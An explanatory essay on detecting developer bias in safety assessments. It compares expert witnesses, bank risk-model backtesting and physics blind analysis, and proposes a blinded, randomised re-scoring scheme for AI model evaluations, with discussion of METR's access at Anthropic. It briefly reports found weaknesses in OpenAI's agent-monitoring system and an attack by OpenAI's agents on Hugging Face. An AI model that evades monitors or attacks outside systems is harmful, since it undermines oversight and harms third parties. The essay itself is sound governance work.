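Bias can also affect which evidence a report emphasises without changing its main rating. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 people trained in credibility assessment judged a child's testimony on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. Their credibility ratings didn't differ significantly by side. But those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the child's account more than those working for the alleged victim's side did, which a comparison of ratings alone would have missed.

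Half of the participants also had to fill in a matrix comparing each piece of evidence with several rival explanations. This had no significant effect on either measure. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect about 80% of the time, so the matrix might still help a little. Otzipka and Volbert cite earlier experiments in which telling people to consider evidence on both sides didn't work either. Short found that reminding people of an expert witness's duties didn't reduce bias, though with 38 participants she could have detected only a large reduction.

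Assessors are also poor judges of their own neutrality. Pacific Standard reports that when Murrie and Boccaccini asked their participants who was most vulnerable to allegiance, public employees named private practitioners, and older and newer experts named each other. It is therefore weak evidence of neutrality when a developer's staff say they felt no pressure. Withholding the information that could sway assessors is more reliable because it doesn't depend on their self-control.

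### What to hide from someone who scores an AI model

The first things to hide from an assessor are the release threshold and the developer's own score, since an assessor who sees either one knows which number would be convenient. The previous model's score is another possible anchor. The model's name, its developer and the planned launch date reveal what is at stake, and a briefing about what the company expects could influence an assessor in the same way as the 15 minutes with the lawyer.

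Blinding can hide useful information. Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues (2021), in *Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR) in New Therapeutic Lung Cancer Trials*, warn that readers who don't know a patient's symptoms may find it harder to recognise pseudo-progression, in which a tumour appears to grow although the treatment is working. Someone testing an AI model likewise needs to know which tools and instructions suit it. Developers could have people who know the model run the tests, and have others score the saved transcripts with names removed. After recording a first score, the scorers could receive more context in stages. However, they couldn't make up for poor elicitation, because they would see only the behaviour that the tests drew out.

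Removing the model's name from transcripts hides nothing from a developer's staff if every transcript comes from that developer's newest model. Mixing in transcripts from retired models and other developers' models makes the blinding more effective and provides something like a control arm. Suppose staff who know the model's identity score a new model six points lower than blinded colleagues do, and score retired models two points lower. About four of the six points would then be specific to the model awaiting release. All six would still matter for the release decision, because the threshold is fixed.

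The second assessor also must not see the first score. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which the two assessors had access to each other's results, and trials in which a blinded committee reviewed the unblinded doctors' findings. Such committees often know the earlier verdict, or they review only the events the doctors reported and so can't find any the doctors missed.

Suppose a developer scores a model at 42 and an outsider working alone would score it at 50. If the outsider sees the 42 and moves halfway towards it, the published scores will be 42 and 46, halving the difference. Many reviewers would go further and endorse any score that seemed roughly right. In the invented series of twelve releases, a reviewer who accepted every in-house score within eight points of the independent one would record only two disagreements, at releases 11 and 12, both permissive. The one-sided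 p-value would rise from 0.019 to 0.25, and the ten endorsements would look like independent confirmation.

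## Banks' own risk models

A bank predicts how much it could lose the next day, and that day's trading shows whether the prediction held. This check works even if everyone has seen the prediction, whereas a second assessor has to be carefully kept from seeing the first score. Supervisors have checked large banks' risk figures this way since the late 1990s.

Large banks have a financial reason to keep their risk estimates low. Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. Riskier banks need more capital, which is expensive to raise, and large banks may calculate their risk with their own models if a supervisor approves the models.

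### Counting the bad days

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) describes how supervisors check a bank's risk model. The Committee is an international group of bank supervisors that sets common standards. Under its rules, a bank states its value-at-risk each day, which is the loss its trading should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an "exception". Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and an accurate model should produce 2.5 on average.

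Each day gives a pair, a stated loss and an actual result, and the supervisor counts only which was larger. The arithmetic is that of the sign test, with a chance of 1/100 in place of 1/2. The probability that an accurate model has five or more exceptions is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{250-k}\approx 0.108$$

The Committee sorts the exception counts into three zones. The bank's capital requirement for trading risk is its ten-day value-at-risk times a multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions.

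| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the true rate is 1% | If it is 2% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years, and a model with twice the expected number of exceptions stays there in 44%. Starting the yellow zone at six exceptions would cut false alarms to 4.1% of years, but the biased model would then stay in the green zone in 61.6%. A test at the 5% level using four years of data would detect the biased model about 85% of the time, though the bank would probably have changed its model by then.

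No single cut-off gives both few false alarms and few misses, so the Committee made the yellow zone a matter of judgement. A bank in that zone faces a higher multiplier unless it can show that its model is sound. The increase is almost automatic in the red zone. A later version of the rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, keeps the same zone boundaries.

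The calculation assumes that each day is independent of the others. But one sudden change in the markets can cause ten exceptions, just as one poor set of tools can spoil an AI model's results on many tasks.

### The price of a low figure

Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk for one day is $10 million. Banks usually convert this to ten days by multiplying by the square root of ten, so an honest bank in the green zone needs, in millions,

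$$10\times\sqrt{10}\times 3\approx 95$$

If the bank reports $8 million instead, it needs only $76 million in capital. If its losses follow a bell curve, they will exceed the reported figure on slightly more than 3% of trading days, or about eight times a year. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75, which brings the capital requirement back to about $95 million (8 × √10 × 3.75).

The penalty therefore only raises the bank's capital requirement to what an honest model would have produced, which is roughly what the Committee intended. The bank keeps what it saved before the penalty, though its supervisor then scrutinizes it more closely. In about one year in ten, the bank would stay in the green zone and face no penalty.

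### Banks that were short of capital

That delay most helps a bank that needs capital now. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether such banks report lower risk. It used 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, from 2002 to 2013. It compared each bank's capital at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during that quarter.

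Counting exceptions avoids confusing a change in a bank's risk-taking with bias in its reporting. A bank short of capital may take more or less risk than before, but an honest bank would adjust its stated loss to match, so exceptions should still occur on 1% of days.

The banks were very cautious in calm years and far too optimistic during the financial crisis. They averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards. Because these errors offset each other, the banks look unbiased over the whole period, with an average of 0.54 exceptions a quarter, slightly below the 0.63 expected. Banks averaged 1.17 exceptions a quarter when their capital was lowest relative to their own usual level, and 0.15 when it was highest.

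A crisis could produce this pattern without any under-reporting, because it reduces capital and makes risk models fail at the same time. Begley and colleagues therefore adjusted for each bank's usual record and for conditions in each quarter. A one-standard-deviation fall in capital was still associated with 1.17 more exceptions. They estimate that this corresponds to understating risk by about 20%, as in the invented example.

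Even after the adjustment, the banks with the worst models may also be the ones that lost the most capital. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared banks on either side of the border between green and yellow. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay green, so it has a good reason to be careful. One with four to eight will probably be yellow anyway and has less to lose. Among banks with two to seven past exceptions, those on the yellow side had 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for those on the green side. Model quality is unlikely to change sharply between three exceptions and four, and the researchers found no such effect at artificial borders elsewhere on the scale.

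This supports the case for a motive, but only 24 observations were in the yellow group, and a bank honestly using a slow model would also tend to have clustered exceptions. Without the crisis quarters, the fully adjusted link between capital and exceptions was indistinguishable from zero. About 70% of the banks showed the pattern individually. If that means 11 of the 16, a one-sided sign test gives p = 0.11.

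### The same borrower at two banks

Loans offer a second check, because a borrower either defaults or doesn't. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied German banks after a 2007 reform let them use their own estimates of each firm's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Of 1,603 banks, 45 chose this approach.

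Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others still under the old ones, where its estimates did not affect how much capital it had to hold. The researchers compared the estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012. Banks predicted that 1.8% of loans under the new rules would default, and 2.6% did. For loans under the old rules, they predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted.

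The two groups of borrowers might have differed, so the researchers also looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan under each set of rules. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within the year. The estimates that determined capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than the estimates that didn't. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a related pattern in loans that several banks had made jointly, where the banks with less capital reported lower risk.

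The German banks' error was larger where they stood to gain more. The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in their estimated risk reduces required capital the most.

| Bank's estimate of default | Actual rate divided by estimate | Capital required per €100 lent | Capital if based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
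| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Sorting loans by the bank's own estimate exaggerates this pattern, because very low estimates are more likely than others to be low by mistake. But if the errors were due only to chance, the highest estimates would have been too high, and they were also too low. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

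The models were slightly better than those awaiting approval at identifying which firms would default, so a supervisor who checked only how well they ranked borrowers would have found no problem.

### Bad faith, bad luck or the winner's curse

An economic downturn can't easily explain the German result, because the gap continued through the recovery and the same banks' other estimates weren't too low. The "winner's curse" is a better alternative explanation. Suppose a firm's true risk is 2%, and two honest banks estimate it at 1.5% and 2.5%. The bank with the lower estimate offers better terms and makes the loan, so only the 1.5% enters the records. Over many loans, the recorded estimates will be too low even though neither bank is biased. Similarly, releasing only the AI models that passed a test makes an unbiased test look permissive.

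The interest rates are evidence against this explanation. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on the loans with the low risk estimates and 7.9% on the others, and the difference remained when the researchers compared loans made to the same firm. A bank that had sincerely misjudged a borrower as safe should have charged less. However, the researchers had to reconstruct the rates and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

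The mismatch between stated risk and actual losses was greater where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs. This counts against another possible explanation, that supervisors made the models too rigid by discouraging banks from overriding them.

The banks' errors don't look like crude falsification. Banks didn't lower their estimates of default risk for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. The underestimates were concentrated in loans made after the reform, and Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Their comparison with actual defaults is good evidence that the estimates tended to be too low, but the evidence about what the banks knew is indirect. The banks' intent hardly matters for their safety, because an honest underestimate leaves as little capital to absorb losses as a deliberate one.

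### A floor under the models

Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank can gain from its own figures. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor", under which a bank's model-based total can't fall below 72.5% of the total from the regulators' standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 60, the bank must use 72.5.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain from biased estimates, but it doesn't measure the bias. A bank whose unbiased estimate would be 95 can still report 75, and one whose unbiased estimate would be 60 has to hold capital it doesn't need. The floor also depends on the standard method being roughly right.

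Governments disagree about whether to keep the floor. Banks have asked the European Union to weaken it, but CEPS's *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026) argues against this because banks' risk figures differ by more than their portfolios can explain. American regulators have dropped the floor from their proposal, according to *US blows the floors off Basel III*. CEPS replies that this is no precedent, since the American plan also removes most of the advanced models the floor was meant to restrain. Britain plans to introduce most of its version of the rules, including a floor, in January 2027, according to Eurofi (2026).

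An equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain size, whatever the developer's own tests found. Nobody would have to prove bias for the rule to work. But size is a rough guide to danger, so the rule would burden some harmless models and miss some dangerous small ones.

### Forecasts that AI developers could score

Some predictions about AI could be back-tested in the same way. Each week, a developer could state a number of successful attacks on its filters that it expects the actual count to exceed in only 5% of weeks. If it is accurate, it should average 2.5 exceptions over 50 weeks, the same as a bank in a year. An accurate developer would have five or more exceptions about 10% of the time, and one whose true exception rate was 10% would have four or fewer about 43% of the time. These probabilities are close to the bank's, so the same zones would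 work almost unchanged. Somebody independent would have to count the attacks, since a developer that overlooked them would appear accurate.

Predictions about capabilities need a number, a deadline and an agreed way to determine the outcome. Anthropic's staff survey had a deadline, but its answer options were too coarse to score. Even if all 16 staff had given precise answers, those answers could have been compared with only one outcome, because they concerned the same model.

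Catastrophes are too rare for this method. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a release leads to catastrophe at 0.1%, and it is really 1%. The chance of no catastrophe in twelve releases would be 89%, compared with 99% if the developer were right, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from an uneventful record. They would need to observe 299 releases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe.

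Counting minor incidents instead of major ones assumes that both have the same causes. The banks' record casts doubt on this, because there were hardly any exceptions in the five years just before the crisis in which their models failed. The back-test also counts a loss slightly over the stated figure the same as a ruinous one, although the Basel Committee tells supervisors to consider the size of the loss as well.

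Safeguards added after a forecast can reverse the apparent direction of its error. Suppose a developer predicts 40 harmful incidents in a model's first year, but 60 would occur without new safeguards. After a bad first week, the developer adds a filter, and only 15 incidents occur that year. The forecast looks too cautious by 25 incidents, although it was too permissive by 20 for the system it described.

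Banks face the same problem when they trade during the day, because the day's profit or loss then comes partly from positions the model didn't assess. Fee income can also hide a trading loss. The Committee therefore urges banks to also calculate the profit or loss they would have made if they had kept the previous evening's positions. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping the original model and filters and running the year's requests through them in isolation. This would show which requests the original system would have answered, but not what harm would have followed or what attackers would have tried next if their first attempts had worked.

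## An internal review whose bias can be measured

Gujarat's repeat readings and the banks' back-tests worked because somebody had decided in advance which figures to compare. An AI developer could set up the same kind of comparison for its own safety assessments. In 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders enough access to make this practical. The terms of METR's work there are well documented, and they changed a great deal between March and October.

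### From a veto to a desk in the office

METR's spring review of Anthropic's claims about automated research began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement to its risk report. The team could ask questions in a shared Slack channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished review on 27 April. Anthropic then checked the text for sensitive information under a nondisclosure agreement. It removed nothing, and METR could have told readers about any removals. But Anthropic could also veto publication, a power METR hoped to end in later agreements.

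A veto can distort the public record even if the company rarely uses it, because readers see only the reviews the company lets through. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so readers could have noticed if it never appeared. A pilot study that METR ran in the same months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI lacked that protection. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the report, but each could drop out silently until it approved the use of its private information.

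In October, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The table compares this arrangement with the spring review, using details from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| | Spring review | October arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| People | A small team | Six METR staff |
| Access | A private supplement and answers to questions | Company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
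| Publication | Anthropic could veto the review | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices |
| Redactions | Sensitive information; METR could say that redactions existed | Narrowly defined categories; METR can dispute them publicly |

Reuters reports that METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, instead describes these as details that Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. The difference matters because reviewers can take into account facts they have seen, even if they don't publish them.

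Anthropic can still veto what some other evaluators publish. It is setting up three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without Anthropic's approval, but those in the lowest need it. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. SecureBio therefore has a reason not to annoy the company in the meantime, whether or not that affects what it writes.

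Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

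### Objections to METR's role

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the same complaint about METR as a whole, which has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

Small teams can find faults. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. But Krell worries about what nobody has time to read, and a search that follows the reviewers' hunches can't show how common faults are elsewhere. A random sample can show this, and its precision depends mostly on how many cases the reviewers draw and hardly at all on the size of the company, just as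 a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for France as for Belgium.

Redactions are a harder problem. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so even limited powers of redaction can remove a lot of important evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. This would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, and notes that METR's own report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face left out its prompts and code.

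METR also depends on the companies for access, and it openly describes the effects. It offered the silent exit in its pilot partly because it needed good working relationships. It contested relatively few redactions, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these decisions may have been sensible, but they all favoured the companies. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. That is difficult for an organisation that can't do this work without the company's permission.

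The financial objection is weaker but has some merit. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. Gyges replies that tokens are the companies' main product and that those given to METR are worth millions of dollars. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less reliant on any developer. Gyges objects that some of its recent funding can be traced to donors who have invested in Anthropic.

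Critics also point to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a revolving door between AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. METR staff contributed to the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

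Disclosing such ties warns readers that a reviewer might be biased, but finding out whether the ties changed any score requires a comparison designed to test for that.

### Eight steps

The design needs a custodian, a person or small organisation that does none of the scoring. The custodian holds the sealed scores, draws the lots and counts the results.

1. Before testing, the developer writes down the tests, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the threshold, and gives the custodian a copy.
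2. The developer's staff finish their assessment and lodge the score with the custodian before any reviewer starts work.
3. The custodian draws cases for re-scoring at random from everything the developer tested, including comfortable passes and models it never released.
4. The custodian removes reviewers with conflicts of interest and assigns the rest to cases by lot.
5. The reviewers score their cases without seeing the in-house score or the threshold.
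6. Anyone who follows up on answers does so at the same rate, and with the same questions, for reassuring and worrying answers.
7. The developer and the reviewers log every change to a score or a conclusion, with the reason and the direction.
8. The custodian publishes the counts, whatever they are.

A developer can register its score without revealing it by publishing a hash of the file that contains it. A hash is a string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, and any later change to the file would give a different hash. The file should also contain a long random string, because otherwise anyone could compute the hash of every score from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

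Including comfortable passes lets reviewers catch large errors, since a broken tool can give a score of 15 to a model whose true danger is 55. Reviewers who check only the close calls will never find that error. They will also tend to pick scores that are high by chance, which makes an unbiased developer look too cautious.

Assigning reviewers by lot prevents a manager from giving the most important model to the most lenient reviewer. It also turns differences between reviewers into random noise, which the custodian can measure by giving some cases to two people. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed a safeguard that would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent the same reviewers from scoring several developers' models. Such shared scoring is a good way to tell a lenient developer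 from a harsh reviewer.

In its staff survey, Anthropic asked a second question only to the five people who gave worrying answers. Equal follow-up would have meant asking the others too. If there isn't time to ask everybody, the developer can follow up with a random half of those who gave worrying answers and a random half of the rest.

The log of changes shows whether a bias entered in the first scores or in the revisions. Suppose the developer's first scores average one point below the blind reviewers' scores, and its final scores average four points below. The revisions then account for three of the four points. The log isn't a test of bias, because honest corrections can go mostly one way.

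The log should also include changes of wording. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which draws on Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions remained. With a log, readers could have checked whether the changes in tone mostly made the incident sound less serious.

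The counts should be easy to publish. A company would have little reason to redact a result like "reviewers scored nine models higher than the developer did and three lower", because it reveals nothing to competitors about computing power or training methods. The custodian should also announce each review before it starts, as medical researchers register their trials, so that a company can't drop out unnoticed. If the developer withholds some cases from the draw, the published counts should include them as missing.

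### How physicists hide the answer from themselves

Hiding the threshold is difficult when a public policy states it. Physicists solved a similar problem by disguising the result instead. In the 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio with an apparatus whose result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees but not to tell him the exact value. Dunnington measured the angle only after finishing the rest of the analysis, so he couldn't steer his result towards the accepted figure.

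The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab used a clock to hide its result from its own researchers. It measured how fast the magnetic axis of muons, heavier relatives of the electron, turns in a magnetic field. Two people outside the research team set the clock that timed the measurements to a slightly wrong rate and kept the true rate secret. The researchers opened the envelopes containing the true rate in February 2021, after they had settled their methods and voted to go ahead.

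A hidden offset lets researchers check their data for faults without learning whether the final answer agrees with theory. Because the offset moves every result by the same amount, they can still see when two detectors disagree.

An AI developer's custodian could add a secret number between −20 and +20 to every total. If the number is +13, the model that scored 42 with one attempt per task, 48 with ten attempts and 53 with credit for partial successes appears to staff as 55, 61 and 66. They can see that their choice of method moves the score by up to 11 points and argue about which method best represents the danger. But they can't tell which methods would put the model below the threshold of 50, because the true score behind a displayed 55 could be anything from 35 to 75. Once they have recorded their choice, the custodian subtracts 13.

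The offset is easy to reveal by accident. If a model fails every task and the screen shows 13, everyone can tell that the offset is 13. An older model with a published score would also reveal it, so the custodian should leave such models out of the batch or give them a separate offset. The people choosing the method should see only the totals, since anyone with the raw task results could calculate the true score.

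Some thresholds are stated in words, such as whether a model could significantly help someone with basic training to make a weapon. An offset doesn't work for these, but the developer can split the question by having reviewers rate the model's help with each stage of the work. The custodian could then combine the ratings by a rule fixed beforehand, so the reviewers wouldn't need to know how many stages the model must help with for its help to count as significant.

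When a team finds a real mistake after seeing the answer, it should correct the mistake but publish both results, because people search harder for mistakes when they dislike an answer. The offset doesn't correct errors in the measurement itself. If the tools were poor, the score will still be too low after the custodian removes the offset.

### Giving reviewers context in stages

Reviewers may object that they can't judge a model fairly with so much hidden from them. For example, they might not be able to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked an ability or because a server crashed. Controlling the order in which reviewers receive information addresses this problem. Forensic laboratories use a version of this called linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner documents a fingerprint from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's.

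For an AI model, reviewers could first score the transcripts using only the task instructions and the technical logs. They would then learn which model it was and how the developer had set it up, and could revise their score. Next they would read the developer's reasoning with the numbers removed. They would see the in-house score and the threshold last. The custodian would keep the score from every stage.

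Suppose the reviewers start at 50, fall to 47 when they learn that a tool had been giving away answers, stay at 47 after reading the developer's reasoning, and drop to 44 when they see the developer's score of 42. The first revision has a good technical explanation. The last looks like anchoring, since the score was the only new information. The bias calculation should therefore use 47, which gives a paired difference of −5 instead of −2. The people deciding on release can still see all the scores.

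Employee-level access makes this kind of blinding harder. METR's six staff have desks at Anthropic, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, so they are likely to hear what the company thinks of a model long before they score it. One solution is for the embedded staff to check that the list of cases is complete and the logs are genuine, while other reviewers score the cases on isolated company computers. Anthropic would then have to let a few more people see its transcripts, but the scorers wouldn't need access to the rest of its internal systems.

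### One year at an invented developer

Suppose a developer finishes twelve models in a year, including some that it doesn't release. It tests each on several hundred tasks and scores every transcript for danger from 0 to 100. The custodian draws 40 transcripts per model for blind re-scoring. Since one bad decision can affect a whole assessment, the custodian averages the 40 differences between the original and blind scores for each model and analyses the twelve averages.

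With $k$ models and $m$ transcripts per model, the standard error of the average lean is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/m}{k}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the differences among one model's transcripts, and $\tau$ is how much the developer's lean varies between models. If $\sigma$ is 20 points and $\tau$ is 3, the standard error is about 1.26 points. These values of $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are guesses that the first year's data would replace. The table shows the average permissive lean that each plan would detect 80% of the time, using a one-sided t-test at the 5% level with the direction fixed in advance.

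| Models | Transcripts per model | Total transcripts | Detectable lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 5.4 points |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 3.3 points |
| 12 | 160 | 1,920 | 2.6 points |
| 6 | 80 | 480 | 4.4 points |

Increasing the transcripts from 40 to 160 quadruples the work but gains only 0.7 points, because more transcripts can't reduce the variation between models. Covering more models helps more. The custodian should also publish the signs of the twelve averages, but a sign test would detect a lean of 3.3 points only about half the time.

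Since re-scoring can't detect weak elicitation, the custodian also picks four of the twelve models at random for a complete retest, with two people spending 20 working days on each. The retests take 160 person-days. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on every one of the 480 transcripts, re-scoring adds another 60. A team of six could do the full 220 person-days in about a sixth of a working year, though it couldn't read everything at a frontier developer.

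The developer and the custodian should agree before the year starts on how to respond to each possible result. With a standard error of 1.26, an average permissive lean of 2.3 points or more is statistically significant. If the average paired difference is −4, the 90% interval runs from −6.3 to −1.7. Under a cautious rule, the developer would then add 6.3 points to every in-house score until the next annual review. A model that scored 44 would count as 50.3 and need the stricter safeguards.

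The four retests need a separate rule, because four pairs are too few for a significance test. If a retest scores a model at 50 or above after the developer scored it below 50, the stricter safeguards should apply at once while both teams look for the reason. If the typical error were three points, a model with a true danger of 46 would reach 50 in about 9% of retests. Some false alarms seem acceptable when the safeguards already exist.

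An average difference of −1 would not trigger the added margin, but it would not rule out bias either. Its interval runs from −3.3 to +1.3, so the developer could still have a bias of three points. The developer should publish that interval instead of reporting that it found no bias.

### Detecting a lean and convincing outsiders

Detecting bias takes less independence than critics of METR demand. Even a developer's own employees could do some of the blind re-scoring. Outside reviewers are better, because comparing employees' blind scores with those of colleagues who know the threshold would not reveal any optimism that the whole company shares. But a reviewer with friends at the company can do little to help them if the reviewer doesn't know which model a transcript comes from, what score the company gave it or where the threshold is.

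Outsiders have no reason to believe such a result if the company ran the whole review. They can't see whether the reviewers were blind, whether the draw was fair or whether anyone dropped inconvenient cases. The custodian therefore needs the strictest independence, with no shares in the developer, no prospect of a job there and a guaranteed right to publish. A central fund could pay the custodian, as one did for Gujarat's auditors. Finding one such organisation is much easier than staffing every review with experts who have no ties to a small field.

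An independent review without this design might be widely trusted, but nobody could measure its bias. This would be true even of an accounting firm with no connection to AI, if it knew the company's verdict and chose which documents to read. Personal ties also matter more when the work consists of interpretation. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving required many judgement calls about a single company whose identity nobody could hide. For work like that, Cotra's proposal to publish the evidence is a better protection than blinding.

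### The proposals and rules of 2026

Several of the main proposals of 2026 would provide some of what is needed to measure bias, though none is chiefly about measuring it. Embedded assessment gives outsiders a chance to check the full list of a developer's tests, including those on unreleased models. A random sample of tests has to be drawn from that full list.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. These levels help readers judge how much to rely on an audit. They don't show the direction of the developer's errors, because even a very thorough auditor might examine only suspicious results. An auditor at any level could also check a random sample of passing results with modest extra effort.

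Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a common way to describe evaluators' access, covering what they can do with the model, what they learn about it and how long they have. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. For measuring bias, the reviewer's access matters mainly in comparison with the developer's, because an outside reviewer who is rushed can make the developer look cautious. If both sides reported their access in the same terms, readers could spot an unequal comparison.

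The White House accord of September 2026 covers more companies, but it is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. RBC-Ukraine reports that the document lacks clear instructions for carrying out the reviews. The outlet also reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

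Illinois has a law on audits, which goes further than a pledge. A developer can't cancel a legally required audit because it dislikes the findings. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and under the old system auditors still passed most of the plants that were breaking the dust limit. An audit law would do more to prevent false passes if it also stopped developers from choosing their auditors and required blind re-scoring of a random sample of passes.
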